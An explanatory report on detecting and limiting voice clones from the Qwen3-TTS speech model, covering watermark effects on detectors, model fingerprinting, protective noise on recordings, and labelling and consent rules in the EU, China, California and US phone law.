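Watermarks in other models could even make Qwen3-TTS clones harder to detect. Müller and Debus trained two copies of the detector AASIST on the same recordings, but for one copy they added the PerTh watermark to all the synthetic speech. That copy learned to look for the watermark. It missed 80% of unmarked synthetic clips, compared with 37% for the other copy. It also flagged 58% of genuine recordings as fake when the researchers added the watermark to them, compared with 0.3% for the other copy.

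A commercial detector was less affected. Adding the PerTh watermark to genuine English speech raised its false-alarm rate from about 4% to 13%, but the detector still caught nearly all synthetic clips, with or without a watermark. In the experiment, training the detector on both real and synthetic speech, each with and without watermarks, removed the effect almost completely.

A watermark alone does not prove that a voice is synthetic, because someone could add one to a genuine recording to discredit it.

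### Fingerprints for models

A model fingerprint helps a developer show that someone else's service runs its model. *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the owner makes tiny changes to a recording of one speaker so that the protected model produces a voice closer to a second speaker's. Unrelated models should keep the first voice. The owner sends the recording to the suspected service with several different texts and counts how often the second voice comes back. In tests on five speech models, which did not include Qwen3-TTS, the method worked in 96.4% of attempts, with false positives in 5.8%.

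This protects companies from model theft but does little for people whose voices are cloned. It tests a running service, so it can't reveal which model made a recording that a victim received. Alibaba has less need for it, since anyone may reuse Qwen3-TTS, though it could help show that a service had repackaged the model without the required credit.

### Protecting recordings before anyone clones them

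Speakers can also add protective noise to their recordings before they publish them. The noise is a small change *δ* to the recording *x* that people should barely notice but that confuses the cloning model. A typical method looks for the *δ* that maximises

|*E*(*x* + *δ*) − *E*(*x*)|

while keeping *δ* below a set loudness. *E* is a speaker encoder, so the altered recording sounds like the same person to a listener but like someone else to the software.

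Jin and colleagues tried several such methods on 18 cloning models, including Qwen3-TTS. The two strongest, SafeSpeech and a variant called SPEC, made clones worse for most of the models, and ordinary noise-removal software restored only part of the quality. Yue and colleagues are more pessimistic and cite a purpose-built tool that largely removes this kind of protection. The findings are compatible because a casual user with ordinary software is easier to stop than a determined attacker with a specialized tool.

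Protective noise also can't help with recordings that are already public, or with calls and voice messages that other people record. Most people therefore have more than enough unprotected speech for someone to clone their voice.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of systems that generate audio to mark the output in a form that software can read. People who use such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The disclosure requirements are lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work.

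Under the deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026 to amend the Act, systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Qwen3-TTS came out in January, so it qualified for this grace period, which has now ended.

The Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50. It is less clear whether publishing weights counts as providing an AI "system", since the Act treats a model as only one part of a system. Alibaba also published software to run the weights and a public web demo, which strengthens the case that the duty applies to it. A company that sells speech from Qwen3-TTS under its own name in the EU is more clearly a provider and should add its own marking. For most companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

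### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Online services that generate synthetic speech must add a label people can notice, such as a spoken notice or distinctive sound in the audio, or a visible notice in the app. They must also add a label to the file's metadata that identifies the service. A service may leave out the noticeable label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record.

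Users who post synthetic speech online must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels. Separate rules from 2023 require voice-editing services to tell users to get consent from the person whose voice is edited. These duties help explain the label clause in Alibaba Cloud's trial terms. They apply to Alibaba when it provides a service, but probably not when it only publishes the model's weights, because a downloaded model runs without any online service.

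### California

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden provenance data in synthetic images, video and audio, offer users a visible or audible label, and provide a free detection tool. Violations cost $5,000 per day.

Whether this law covers Alibaba for Qwen3-TTS depends on how regulators count users, and the download figures are too inflated to answer that. If the law does apply, it conflicts with the model's Apache 2.0 licence. Covered companies must require licensees to keep the marking function and must revoke the licence of anyone who removes it, but Apache 2.0 doesn't allow Alibaba to revoke a licence for that reason.

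A further rule, starting on 1 January 2027, bars websites that offer model weights for download from knowingly providing generative systems that lack the required disclosures. This could directly affect Hugging Face's pages for Qwen3-TTS.

### Cloned voices in US phone calls

In February 2024, the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use such a voice, except in cases such as emergencies. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

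The ruling followed calls in New Hampshire that used a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind them $6 million. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law in private lawsuits, but a cloned voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" well.

This law places the duty on whoever makes the call. Publishing a speech model does not break it, and a company that only hosts one is usually not the caller.

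### Who has to do what

| Rule | Publisher of open weights | Service | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Possibly, if the release counts as a system | Must mark the output | Must disclose deepfakes, unless use is private |
| China, labelling measures | Probably not | Must label audio and metadata | Must declare synthetic speech when posting it |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Only with over a million monthly users | Only with over a million monthly users | No direct duty |
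| US, artificial voices in calls | No | Usually not | Caller needs consent |

Legislators have already postponed the California start date and part of Article 50, so a company planning a product should check the current texts.

Fraud is illegal in all of these places with or without a label. China's Civil Code also protects a person's voice in a similar way to their image. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 lets people sue over unauthorised copies of their voice, and it also covers those who distribute software whose primary purpose is to make such copies. A general speech model with many lawful uses probably falls outside that definition, but a website that offers ready-made celebrity clones might not.
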